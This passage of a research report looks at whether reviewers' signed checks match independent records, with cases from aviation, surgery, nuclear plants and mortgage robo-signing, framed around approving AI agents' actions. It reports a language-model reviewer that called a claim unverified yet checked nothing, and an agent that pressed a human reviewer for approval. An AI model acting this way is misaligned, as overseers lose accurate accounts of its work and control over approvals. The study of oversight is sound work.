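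Other factors explained much more of the difference between the two groups. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects in changes that spread over many directories. Those who had done more past reviews also missed more, possibly because they were overloaded. The type of defect mattered too. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can recognise from a line or two, but missed 72 of 81 failures to check input properly. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers struggle with defects that they can recognise only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. A reviewer could therefore spend longer on the changed lines and still lack the information needed to find such a defect.

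Time spent on drug alerts is also hard to connect with good decisions. Messages in the Massachusetts medical group were on screen for a median of 15 seconds, but that doesn't show how many physicians handled them correctly. Researchers could test whether longer looks lead to better responses by combining the times with expert judgements of each decision, like those the Harvard researchers made of overridden alerts.

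### Checking AI-made adverts with and without help

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at people and machines checking the output of AI systems. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied 15-second video adverts that an AI system makes from online product listings. The adverts often contain errors in product details, such as an extra pocket on trousers. Reviewers go through each advert scene by scene and mark where the product doesn't match its photographs. Normally they also see warnings from AI "judges", which they can accept or reject.

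On 60 adverts, a majority of the reviewers who saw the warnings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who checked the same adverts without warnings marked 26% on average. One of the two had reviewed these adverts both ways, and marked 57% of scenes when they saw the warnings and 19% when they didn't.

Reviews without warnings were also shorter, with a median of 2.9 minutes compared with 4.1. To see whether this explained the gap, Agarwaal and colleagues looked only at the unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. These reviewers marked 35% of all scenes, while the majority with warnings marked 65% on the same adverts, so the difference in time did not fully explain the gap.

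But marking more scenes doesn't show that reviewers caught more errors, because nobody had independently established which scenes in these adverts were faulty. Only 46% of the product judge's warnings were correct in a separate test against labels from people who had not seen its output, yet the reviewers accepted 75% of its warnings on the 120 adverts in the main round. The real adverts may have contained more faults than the test scenes, or the reviewers may have trusted the judge too much. The extra marks probably include both real errors that people had overlooked and false alarms that they accepted.

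The comparison of long reviews was also exploratory. The reviewers chose how long to take, so a long review could reflect careful checking, a difficult advert or an interruption. One unaided reviewer's median time fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 adverts to 1.5 for the last 20, while the share of scenes they marked fell from 25% to 12%. This fits the idea that people notice less when they speed up. The later adverts might also have contained fewer obvious faults, but that is less likely because the same reviewer had marked about as many scenes in the last 20 as in the first 20 when the warnings were visible.

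### An AI reviewer that stopped looking things up

Lijo's experiment had exact answers, but its reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received short briefs with nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, which Lijo had planted. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, detection rose with coverage:

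| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With a single lookup, the model caught 32% of the errors. A random lookup would have caught 15%, so the model was fairly good at picking out suspicious figures.

In another part of the experiment, the model could make as many lookups as it wanted, but its instructions put a price on each one. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs and told the model an error rate for the program that had drafted them. The model caught every error when the stated rate was 30%. When the stated rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

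Lijo then repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the program's record as unverified, but the instruction didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and 7 wrong figures got through. These reviews would have looked suitably sceptical in a log of the model's comments alone, without a log of its lookups to show that it had not checked.

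Across these tests, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the wrong figure. It corrected none of the 16 errors in reviews where it didn't look up such a line.

People who approve an agent's actions may not behave this way. Once the model had looked up the right line, it only had to compare two numbers, and it always detected the difference. Human reviewers can look at the right line and still miss the error, as the clinicians did with lung nodules.

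## Do signed checks match what independent recordings show?

In Lijo's experiment, the language model wrote that a claim was unverified, and only the log of its lookups showed that it then checked nothing. A company can likewise test people's statements about their checks against recordings that those people did not make. Evidence from aviation and surgery suggests that the statements and recordings often differ, and that the cause is often habit. People gradually drop a check, or do it differently from the written procedure, while the paperwork stays the same.

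### The locked controls at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the controls locked. The jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not released the gust lock, which stops wind from damaging the control surfaces while the aircraft is parked.

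The manufacturer's checklist contains a step that would have revealed the problem. After starting the engines, a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in each direction. The flight recorder showed that the crew did not do this.

The aircraft also carried a second recorder that copied flight data to a removable memory card. The card held the accident takeoff and 175 earlier ones, all by the same two pilots over nine months. Investigators checked how far the controls had moved before each of the earlier takeoffs:

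| What the pilots moved fully | Takeoffs |
|---|---|
| All three controls | 2 |
| One or two of the three | 16 |
| None | 157 |

The crew had therefore skipped the complete check before all but two of these takeoffs. The NTSB gives the share as 98%.

The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and the owners warned in a letter that pilots could lose their jobs for ignoring procedures. The chief pilot, who was one of the two pilots, was responsible for enforcing the procedures. The company passed outside safety audits in 2010 and 2012. In 2012, the auditor confirmed that the company's checklists matched the manufacturer's, and relied on yearly simulator tests to show that the pilots used them properly. The auditor did not watch a flight because none took place during the audit.

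A colleague's memory would have been misleading too. A pilot who had flown with one of the two men several years earlier recalled a complete control check before each flight. That may well have been true then, but the NTSB thinks the crew's habits had probably changed through "procedural drift". When people repeat a check for years and never find a fault, it starts to seem less important, and they may begin to skip it. Two pilots who fly almost only with each other can drift together, because no newcomer is there to notice.

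The aircraft also had a mechanical safeguard that was supposed to keep the throttles almost closed while the gust lock was on. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as the design allowed. The Federal Aviation Administration had accepted a review of engineering drawings as proof that the safeguard worked, and nobody had tested it on an aircraft.

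### How common skipped control checks are

The NTSB found no data on how often other business pilots skip the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and no valid check before 2,923 (2.03%). In total, 17.66% of flights did not meet the manufacturer's requirements.

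The Bedford crew was therefore much worse than average, but incomplete checks were common. They may be even more common across business aviation as a whole, because the data came from operators with flight data monitoring programmes. Only about 1% of business operators had such a programme, and those operators may be more careful than the rest.

Some of the apparent failures may have been adequate checks. The analysts had to set a threshold for full movement that allowed for sensor accuracy and small differences in how mechanics adjust the controls. A pilot who moved the rudder almost to its limit could fall just short of that threshold. Manufacturers also describe the check differently. These explanations are less plausible for flights where none of the controls moved far enough than for partial checks.

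News of the accident had little lasting effect on the overall rate, which was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. The share of flights with no valid check did fall, from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards. But it peaked in January 2013, more than a year before the accident, so part of the fall probably had other causes.

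### What routine flight data can and cannot show

Many airlines routinely analyse data from their flights, even when nothing has gone wrong. To find skipped control checks, the software tests whether each control moved far enough in both directions between engine start and takeoff, then counts the flights that fail. Analysts can track the failure rate over time without reviewing individual flights.

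Missing the check on 173 of 175 takeoffs is a habit rather than a one-off lapse. Flight data can reveal such habits even at large airlines. Most airlines require crews to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft's speed has not settled in time. The NTSB cites figures from airline monitoring programmes showing that crews continued 97% of unstable approaches.

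Flight data are good evidence of the control check because a pilot cannot do it without moving the controls. Many other checks consist only of looking, and flight data do not record them. The G-IV's manual includes both the control check and a check that consists only of looking. As the aircraft accelerates through about 60 knots, air pressure pushes the elevators towards neutral and the control column moves with them, and the pilots are supposed to confirm that this happens.

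On all 175 earlier takeoffs, the recorder showed the elevators moving at the expected speed, but not whether either pilot was watching. At Bedford the elevators stayed still, and the crew kept accelerating. The NTSB thinks the pilots were probably not watching closely because they had likely never had a locked elevator during a takeoff. An eye tracker could have shown where they were looking, but pilots in simulators have looked at the right display and still missed what it meant.

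### Answering a checklist without looking

On an airliner, one pilot usually reads out each checklist item and the other checks it and answers aloud. The answer is a statement that someone has checked the item. To see how well this works, an airline pilot sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report 899 of them, or about 15 per flight:

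| Type of deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |

In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or gave a wrong answer. One first officer never looked up from the checklist card to the switches overhead. A captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. On a voice recording, both checks would probably have sounded complete. Data on the position of the air supply valve could have revealed the captain's mistake, but data on switch positions could not show that the first officer had not looked up.

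*Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), a magazine article by the same researchers, describes how easily this happens. A pilot glances over a panel of six switches and two dials, and everything seems to be in its usual place. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one dial and replies "Set".

These lapses were a small share of what the crews did. One airline's checklists contained 197 items, and pilots could get each item wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimate the error rate at well under 1% per opportunity. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. The count is imprecise because each flight had only one observer, who judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. The pilots knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

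In the study, pilots flying together for the first time averaged 22.4 deviations per flight, compared with 14.2 for those who had flown together before. This complicates the idea that familiar colleagues drift into bad habits, but only eight flights had a new pair, and the difference was marginally significant. The familiar pairs may also have flown with many other colleagues, unlike the two pilots at Bedford. Still, a company that rotates the people who review an agent's work to prevent drift might get more mistakes because they are not used to working together.

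One first officer made checking more reliable by pointing at each overhead switch while calling it out. Pointing drew both pilots' attention to the switch and made the check visible to the other pilot.

### What nurses ticked and what the video showed

Operating theatres provide a more direct comparison, because staff there record in writing that they completed each check. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Staff are meant to confirm each item aloud so the whole team hears it.

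Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the written record with video and audio recordings of the same 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The hospital's checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks in the patient's electronic record. On average, nurses had ticked 89% of the items, but the researchers heard staff address only 47% of them at the right stage.

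The gap varied greatly between items:

| Item | Ticked in the record | Heard at the right stage | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 39 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Staff always confirmed it aloud |
| Pulse oximeter works | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Staff checked it silently |
| Patient positioned correctly | 43 of 45 | 0 of 45 | If staff mentioned it, they usually did so before anaesthesia |
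| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 42 of 42 | 15 of 36 | Staff always counted aloud, but often too early |
| Team members introduced | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 | Introductions were rare |

So 47% is not the share of checks that staff carried out, because they did some before the patient entered the room, too early for the researchers to count. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, may also have been working properly in every operation. But even when there is an innocent explanation for why a check wasn't counted, a risk can remain. For example, if staff count the sponges well before closing the wound, the count may be out of date when they close it.

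Other gaps are harder to explain. The final stage of the checklist was missing from the video in nine operations but from the written record in only three. So in at least six operations, a nurse recorded a final check that the video did not show at the right time.

The ticks also look routine. In 31 of the operations, nurses ticked the same 12 of the 15 items in the first stage. In the other 14, they left the same five of these items blank. This suggests they often ticked items in groups instead of one by one as the team confirmed them. The nurse was also recording other people's work, such as the check of the anaesthesia machine.

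The study covers a single operating room, but other hospitals have found similar gaps. A US hospital had reported that staff followed the checklist 97.6% of the time, but sound recordings showed precise use only 73.6% of the time (Patient Safety Solutions, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*). Brown, Bermingham and colleagues observed 3.5% compliance at a hospital in Adelaide (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*). Staff know about the problem too. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and concluded that staff often recorded checklists as complete when they were not (*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, 2014).

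The percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on what counts as compliance. Suppose staff complete each of 28 items 90% of the time, and a lapse on one item doesn't make others more likely. They would complete 90% of the items overall, but all 28 items on only about 5% of the checklists (0.9 to the power of 28).

Unreliable records can also mislead research. Møller and colleagues describe a study of 101 Ontario hospitals that found the checklist had no effect on complications or deaths, although reported use was 98%. Critics pointed out, among other things, that the hospitals had reported their own use. If staff ticked boxes without doing the checks, the study could not show whether the checks prevent harm.

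### Pairing a reviewer's statement with a separate trace

In the lean log, the reviewer of the supplier payment signs the statement "I confirm that this account belongs to the supplier." An auditor would struggle to check this against anything, because the reviewer doesn't say how they know. A statement about a specific action is easier to check. If the reviewer says they phoned the supplier, the company's phone system may have recorded the call automatically.

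With invented values, the combined record could look like this:

```
statement       Called the supplier on the number in the contract.
                They confirmed the new account.
stated_at       2026-11-18T14:09:50Z
trace_source    phone system
number_called   same as in contract
call_started    2026-11-18T14:05:12Z
call_length     3 minutes 41 seconds
```

The phone system shows that someone called the right number but not what they discussed. The reviewer's statement supplies the missing part, and an auditor can ask the supplier whether it is true. Other checks can have similar pairs:

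| Reviewer's statement | Separate trace | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the change request" | The interaction log shows when it was open | Whether the reviewer read it |
| "I tested the agent's code" | The test server has a record of running this version | Whether the tests covered the dangerous part |
| "The legal team agreed" | A lawyer's own message says so | Whether the lawyer saw the final version |

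The trace has to come from a source that the reviewer doesn't fill in, because a second tick box on the approval screen would only add another statement from the reviewer. The person who did the check should also report it, and do so straight away. In Copenhagen, one nurse ticked the boxes for several people's work, which made it easier for the record to differ from what they had done.

Some checks don't need a statement from the reviewer. Software can compare the new account number with the payment history and show the reviewer any difference. Asking the reviewer to confirm that they made this comparison would add a routine box to tick without making the payment safer.

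### What to conclude when the two disagree

If the reviewer says they called the supplier but the phone system has no record of the call, the right response depends on whether the payment has gone out. If it hasn't, the company can hold the payment and have someone call the supplier. This takes a few minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the reviewer was careless.

If the money has gone, the company needs to know how likely an innocent explanation is. The reviewer may have used their own mobile phone or a colleague's desk phone. Suppose reviewers report 1,000 calls, and the phone system misses 4% of the calls they really make. The meaning of a missing record then depends on how many calls they skipped:

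| Calls skipped | Missing records from skipped calls | Missing records from real calls | Share of missing records that are skipped calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 40 | 20% |
| 200 | 200 | 32 | 86% |

In a careful team, most missing records would have an innocent explanation, such as a call the phone system failed to log, so a manager who treated each one as proof of neglect would usually be wrong. Most would reflect real neglect if the team had become careless. The company can estimate how many real calls the phone system misses by making test calls from the phones reviewers use.

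Repeated mismatches are stronger evidence. If a reviewer has no call record for 15 of 20 payments and the system misses only 4% of calls, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a reviewer who nearly always uses their own phone would produce the same pattern, so the company should ask the reviewer and check that phone's call history before concluding that the reviewer skipped the calls. A false statement can also come from habit rather than a deliberate lie.

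A missing trace is the strongest evidence of a skipped check when the reviewer cannot do the check without leaving one, as with moving an aircraft's controls or opening a document that exists only in the approval system. It is weaker evidence for a phone call, which the reviewer could make on another device, or for a comparison of two account numbers on the screen, which the reviewer could do without touching the mouse.

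When almost everyone departs from a procedure in the same way, the procedure may be at fault. In all 45 Copenhagen operations, nobody mentioned the patient's position at the stage where the checklist called for it. The hospital could consider moving the item to when staff normally deal with it. Dismukes and Berman found that most crews used one airline checklist differently from its written instructions, and suggested that the instructions might not suit real flights. If reviewers regularly call suppliers before the approval prompt appears, the company should link those earlier calls to the approval instead of requiring a second one.

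The reverse mismatch, where records show a check that no one reported, is usually less worrying. In six Copenhagen operations, staff confirmed the patient's identity aloud but the nurse did not tick the box. A reviewer may likewise call the supplier and forget to report it. The company still needs to know what the supplier said, since the supplier may have denied changing its account.

Comparing statements with traces can also show whether a change in procedure works. The Adelaide hospital changed its checklist process and measured the results in five rounds, and Brown and colleagues report that checklist use rose from 3.5% to 63%. A company could do the same with supplier calls by tracking the monthly share of account changes that have a matching call record.

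## Can reviewers, employers or agents game the records?

A company that tracks the share of account changes with a matching call record will learn something about its reviewers, but it may learn less if it tells them the share must reach 95%. A reviewer in a hurry can call the supplier, ask about something else and approve the payment. The phone system records a call to the right number, so the share rises even though nobody has asked about the bank details.

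This is the target effect: a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to raise the measure itself. A sign of careful review is useful only if careful reviewers produce it more often than careless ones:

strength of a sign = share of careful reviewers who produce it ÷ share of careless reviewers who produce it

Suppose 90% of careful reviewers open the change request, compared with 30% of careless ones. The strength of an opened request as evidence of care is the ratio of these rates, which is 3. If half the reviewers are careful, 75% of those who open the request are careful. The company then rewards people for opening every document, and 85% of careless reviewers now open the request, while the rate for careful reviewers stays at 90%. The strength falls to about 1.06, and only 51% of those who open the request are careful.

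American doctors' notes may show this effect. In 1995, the agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid began to tie doctors' payments to what they documented. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency doctors with what observers saw and recorded during 180 patient visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. In a typical note, the doctor documented discussing symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings typically supported five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented discussions and 53.2% of the documented examinations that an observer could have seen.

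Much of the first gap came from a stock sentence stating that all other systems were normal, which doctors used in more than half of the notes. The unsupported entries also mostly concerned less important checks. When patients came in with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers confirmed 6 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations, but 52 of 55 documented examinations of the affected area. The doctors seem to have done the important checks and padded their notes with others. Berdahl and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors whose pay didn't depend on their notes, so software that fills in text automatically may explain the padding as much as pay does.

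### What it costs to fake each kind of record

Reviewers have little reason to fake a check if faking it takes as much work as doing it. The costs differ a lot between records:

| Record | What faking it costs the reviewer | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The seconds themselves, though the reviewer can spend them on something else | Many decisions just after a minimum time |
| Clicks | About a second per document | Documents open too briefly to read |
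| Scrolling | A few seconds per document | A steady scroll that never pauses |
| Gaze | Almost as much time as reading, since the eyes have to stay on the page | Missed errors in places where the reviewer looked |
| Reasons | Almost nothing for a stock phrase; a specific reason requires reading the evidence | The same wording on many payments, or details that don't fit the documents |
| Edits | A few seconds for a change of wording; correcting a real mistake requires understanding it | Edits that never change the decision |
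| Seeded tests | As much as a real review, unless the reviewer can recognise the tests or someone gives a warning | Scores that drop when an outsider runs the tests |

Software can now imitate human clicks, which makes records of time, clicks and scrolling cheaper still to fake.

### Simulated typing and copied notes

In May 2024, the US bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management unit after reviewing allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes that wording from the bank's disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. People presumably simulate keyboard activity only if they believe someone counts keystrokes as work. An approval log that counted a reviewer's active minutes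 would invite the same behaviour.

Copied text is much more common, and often innocent. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier notes. They regard this as an adaptation to the record system. Copying a patient's medical history can be sensible, because it doesn't change from one day to the next.

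But copying can also produce a record of a check that nobody did that day. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied daily notes from an American intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of the text in notes by residents (trainee doctors) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. In 18 of the 173 notes the researchers checked by hand, the physical examination section consisted entirely of another author's words.

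The researchers compared the copied text with sources such as test results and drug records, and found at least one error in 149 of the 173 notes (86%). One note contained the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. Of the 521 errors, 86 were in a safety checklist. Most errors were omissions. Only one person checked the notes, and Grattan and colleagues didn't check the typed text, so they can't say whether it was more accurate than the copied text.

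The hospital's software stores the origin of every character, so the researchers could separate copied text from typed text. Approval software could also record which parts of a reviewer's reasons were pasted. If a reviewer pasted "sender's address matches earlier emails" into 200 approvals, an auditor could check some of those addresses. The pasting alone doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the checks, because they may have made the same check 200 times and described it in the same words.

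### Inspection rounds at nuclear plants

Operators at nuclear plants make regular rounds of set areas and log the condition of the equipment. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the records of the electronic door locks. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, next to areas he had not entered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned the industry the following month. According to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), similar comparisons had exposed false entries by several operators at the Oyster Creek plant, and the owner of the Millstone plant had found that several operators there had logged rounds they had not completed. Checks at a fourth plant, Haddam Neck, had found nothing.

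The NRC then had its inspectors investigate the problem nationwide. By October 1993, when it published *Verification of Plant Records*, about 30 sites had found at least one mismatch between the logs and the door records. The number is hard to interpret because some plants had more electronic doors and some companies checked far more entries than others. One mismatch at a site also doesn't show that false entries were common there.

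The inspections also found reasons other than laziness. Some operators thought that their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. Others did the first round of a shift carefully and the second much less carefully. At one plant, nobody could reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to keep changing into and out of protective clothing. A company that expects hundreds of careful approvals a day may also be giving its reviewers too little time.

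The practice continued after the warnings. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists a 2016 order about the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where seven people had skipped hourly fire patrols and falsified the logs. A supervisor who had heard about the suspected falsification deliberately did nothing. Three years later, the NRC issued a notice because other Waterford staff had repeatedly failed to visit all the areas on their rounds. Electronic logs didn't prevent false entries either. Between August and October 2016, at least 13 operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered data for rounds they had not completed, according to the NRC (2018), which proposed a fine of $145,000.

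The NRC knew of no problem at Vogtle that anyone had missed as a result. That is reassuring about those three months, but such habits can last when they cause no visible harm, as probably happened with the pilots at Bedford.

### Employers who had staff sign without reading

Employers can also create records of reviews that did not happen. In some US states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and an employee usually swears in an affidavit that they have personally checked the borrower's account. In 2010, reports emerged that staff at large mortgage companies were signing thousands of these affidavits without checking anything, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

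The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG) investigated the five largest companies that managed government-insured mortgages and found that employees at all five routinely swore to facts they had not checked (*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*, 2012). A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day without the supporting documents, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

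Management had set up the work this way. HUD OIG's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that the bank judged employees partly on how many documents they processed. Over two years, its ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents. One manager testified that a vice president had told her that others had verified the information and that she only had to "locate the sticky in which it had Sign Here". Quality control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

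These affidavits had many of the features of a good approval record. They named the signer, explained what the signature meant and carried a notary's stamp. But at three of the five companies, notaries routinely stamped documents without watching anyone sign. Wells Fargo had made some signers "vice president of loan documentation", a position whose only duty was signing affidavits. Having to sign a precise, sworn statement did not make people check. At two companies, HUD OIG also found debts that were miscalculated or lacked supporting evidence.

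Bank of America announced in October 2010 that its own review had found no problems, but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. HUD OIG complained that the bank restricted interviews and supplied incomplete data, so the OIG's figures may leave out some of the signing. In 2012, the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to review reliable evidence before signing.

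### When screeners know a test is coming

A seeded test is hard to fake, but reviewers can easily pass it if someone warns them. In April 2006, undercover staff from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) began testing security at 14 airports. After they had visited three, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, emailed about 388 of its staff under the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described the testers and their methods.

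A senior TSA official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). At least four recipients worked at airports still on the list. Nobody told the inspectors, so they couldn't change their methods for the remaining 11 airports.

The TSA denied that it had meant to tip anyone off. It pointed out that airport police had spread the warning first and argued that the tests had not been compromised. DHS OIG rejected this and concluded that the TSA knew the email was about authorised government testing. But DHS OIG investigated the email, not the test results, so its findings don't show whether the warning helped anyone to pass.

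Later tests provide better evidence about scores. The TSA had teams from headquarters and teams of local airport staff try to get the same types of hidden weapons and fake bombs past its screeners. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyses about 15,600 of these tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In all three six-month periods, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught these items more often when local staff ran the tests. The gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable results each time, though the exact rates are classified.

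GAO staff saw some likely reasons when they watched the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Local teams also bought and assembled some of the test items, so their tests may have been easier. The TSA had been reporting the local scores to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

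### Easy cases and minimum times

An employer can also make reviews look better without falsifying any entries, by averaging coverage across all reviews. Suppose reviewers handle 900 routine renewals, each with one document, and 100 changes of bank details, each with four documents. They open the document for every renewal, but only one of the four for each change of bank details. Their average coverage is 92.5% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 25%), even though they skip most of the evidence where fraud is most likely.

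The choice of seeded errors has a similar effect. If reviewers catch 95% of crude forgeries and 40% of good ones, a test with nine crude forgeries for every good one gives a detection rate of 89.5%. With equal numbers of each, the rate is 67.5%. The manager who designs the test may use mostly crude forgeries because they are quicker to make, without intending to mislead anyone. Reporting the detection rate separately for each type of forgery would reveal the problem.

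An employer can also improve the figures by setting a minimum review time. With a 30-second minimum, 60 prompts take at least half an hour, nearly all of it extra waiting for a reviewer who used to click within a second or two. The employer can then truthfully report that no approval took less than 30 seconds. Similarly, the hospital that required seven-minute colonoscopy withdrawals achieved almost full compliance but did not find significantly more growths.

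The distribution of times can show whether reviewers are just waiting. With invented numbers, one reviewer's 60 decisions might look like this:

| Time before the decision | No rule | Rule, and the reviewer waits | Rule, and the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 35 seconds | 1 | 51 | 9 |
| 35 to 60 seconds | 4 | 4 | 31 |
| Over 60 seconds | 5 | 5 | 20 |

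If a reviewer waits for the button to unlock and then clicks it, their decision times cluster just after 30 seconds. The times usually vary more if the reviewer reads while waiting, because some payments take longer to read than others.

Bunching does not prove neglect, because a skilled reviewer who needs only 15 seconds for a simple payment also has to wait for the button. The company should check how long the reviewer spent on approvals before the rule took effect and whether the reviewer now catches more seeded errors. The bunching will also disappear once reviewers learn that someone is looking for it.

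### Which defences have evidence behind them

Some of the best evidence is for cross-checks between sources. Door records at Seabrook and Oyster Creek exposed false entries that looked normal in the logs. This worked partly because the security department kept the door records for another purpose and the operators couldn't edit them. A door record shows only that someone entered the room, so an operator who knew about the comparison could walk in and straight out. But most of the effort of a round is in getting to the rooms, so an operator who is already in one saves little by not looking at the equipment.

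The same reasoning favours a logger that neither the reviewer nor the agent controls. An agent may shape what the reviewer sees or press the reviewer to approve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test, run with some safeguards off, in which an agent pressed for approval, although the human reviewer refused. Separate software should therefore record what the reviewer's screen showed and what the reviewer did. Making the log tamper-evident exposes later changes to these entries, but not clicks that were faked before they were recorded. The nuclear cases support independent records in general, though they didn't involve approval software.

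Random audits can also find false records, as Oyster Creek's did. They are much better at finding habits than single lapses. If a company audits a random share *q* of approvals and a reviewer has faked *k* of them, then

chance of auditing at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If auditors check a random 5% of approvals, the chance that they check at least one fake is 5% when there is one fake, 64% when there are 20 and 95% when there are 60. They must also be able to recognise a fake, which usually requires a second source such as a phone record. The nuclear cases show that audits can detect false entries, but not how many people audits deter.

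The GAO's comparison is good evidence that it matters who runs unannounced tests. The TSA's Inspection office, which runs a separate set of covert tests, tells the airport's security director only immediately before a test, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round because word spreads quickly. It also excludes results from screeners who have faced the same test item before. A company could have someone outside the payments team choose the seeded errors, vary them, and stop using any that reviewers have begun to recognise.

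Good tests achieve little if nobody acts on the results. Since 2015, Inspection had submitted nine security weaknesses to a TSA process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that five months after receiving serious findings from another round of covert tests, TSA had not responded to them.

The evidence for keeping measures out of pay and rankings is weaker. Bank of America judged staff partly on volume, Cigna sent its doctors scorecards on speed, and Medicare paid doctors according to their notes. All three cases fit the target effect, but none includes a comparison with similar staff who had no such incentive. Operators at the nuclear plants falsified their rounds, though the NRC doesn't mention any bonus for completing them. People can also falsify records to avoid work, and removing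 a reward doesn't remove that motive.

From the 2018 financial year, the TSA judged airport security managers partly on whether their local test results matched those from headquarters. Managers can't meet this target just by helping their screeners pass local tests, because that widens the gap between the two sets of results. TSA officials said the gaps had generally narrowed by early 2018, although those for checkpoints were still over the limit. But a manager could also narrow the gap by making the local tests harder than the headquarters ones, so someone still needs to check how managers meet the target.

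After the 1993 inspections, some nuclear plants also checked whether operators could finish their rounds in the time allowed. Before buying monitoring software, a company can run a similar check by timing a careful reviewer on a normal day's approvals. If the work takes 11 hours and the shift lasts 8, reviewers can clear the queue only by skipping checks.

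## What recording costs reviewers, and who may use the records

If a reviewer has 11 hours of approvals to clear in an 8-hour shift, a detailed log can show it. It can also show that the reviewer spent 48 seconds on the payment that went to a criminal and never opened the change request. A lawyer or manager could quote the 48 seconds and leave out the workload. Supporters of detailed records argue that they protect careful reviewers and expose bad processes. Opponents argue that they are surveillance and make it easier to blame the person with the least power to change how the work is done. In the US, courts can usually obtain a hospital's logs, while airlines and pilots negotiated limits on who may use their flight data.

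### Hospital logs in malpractice cases

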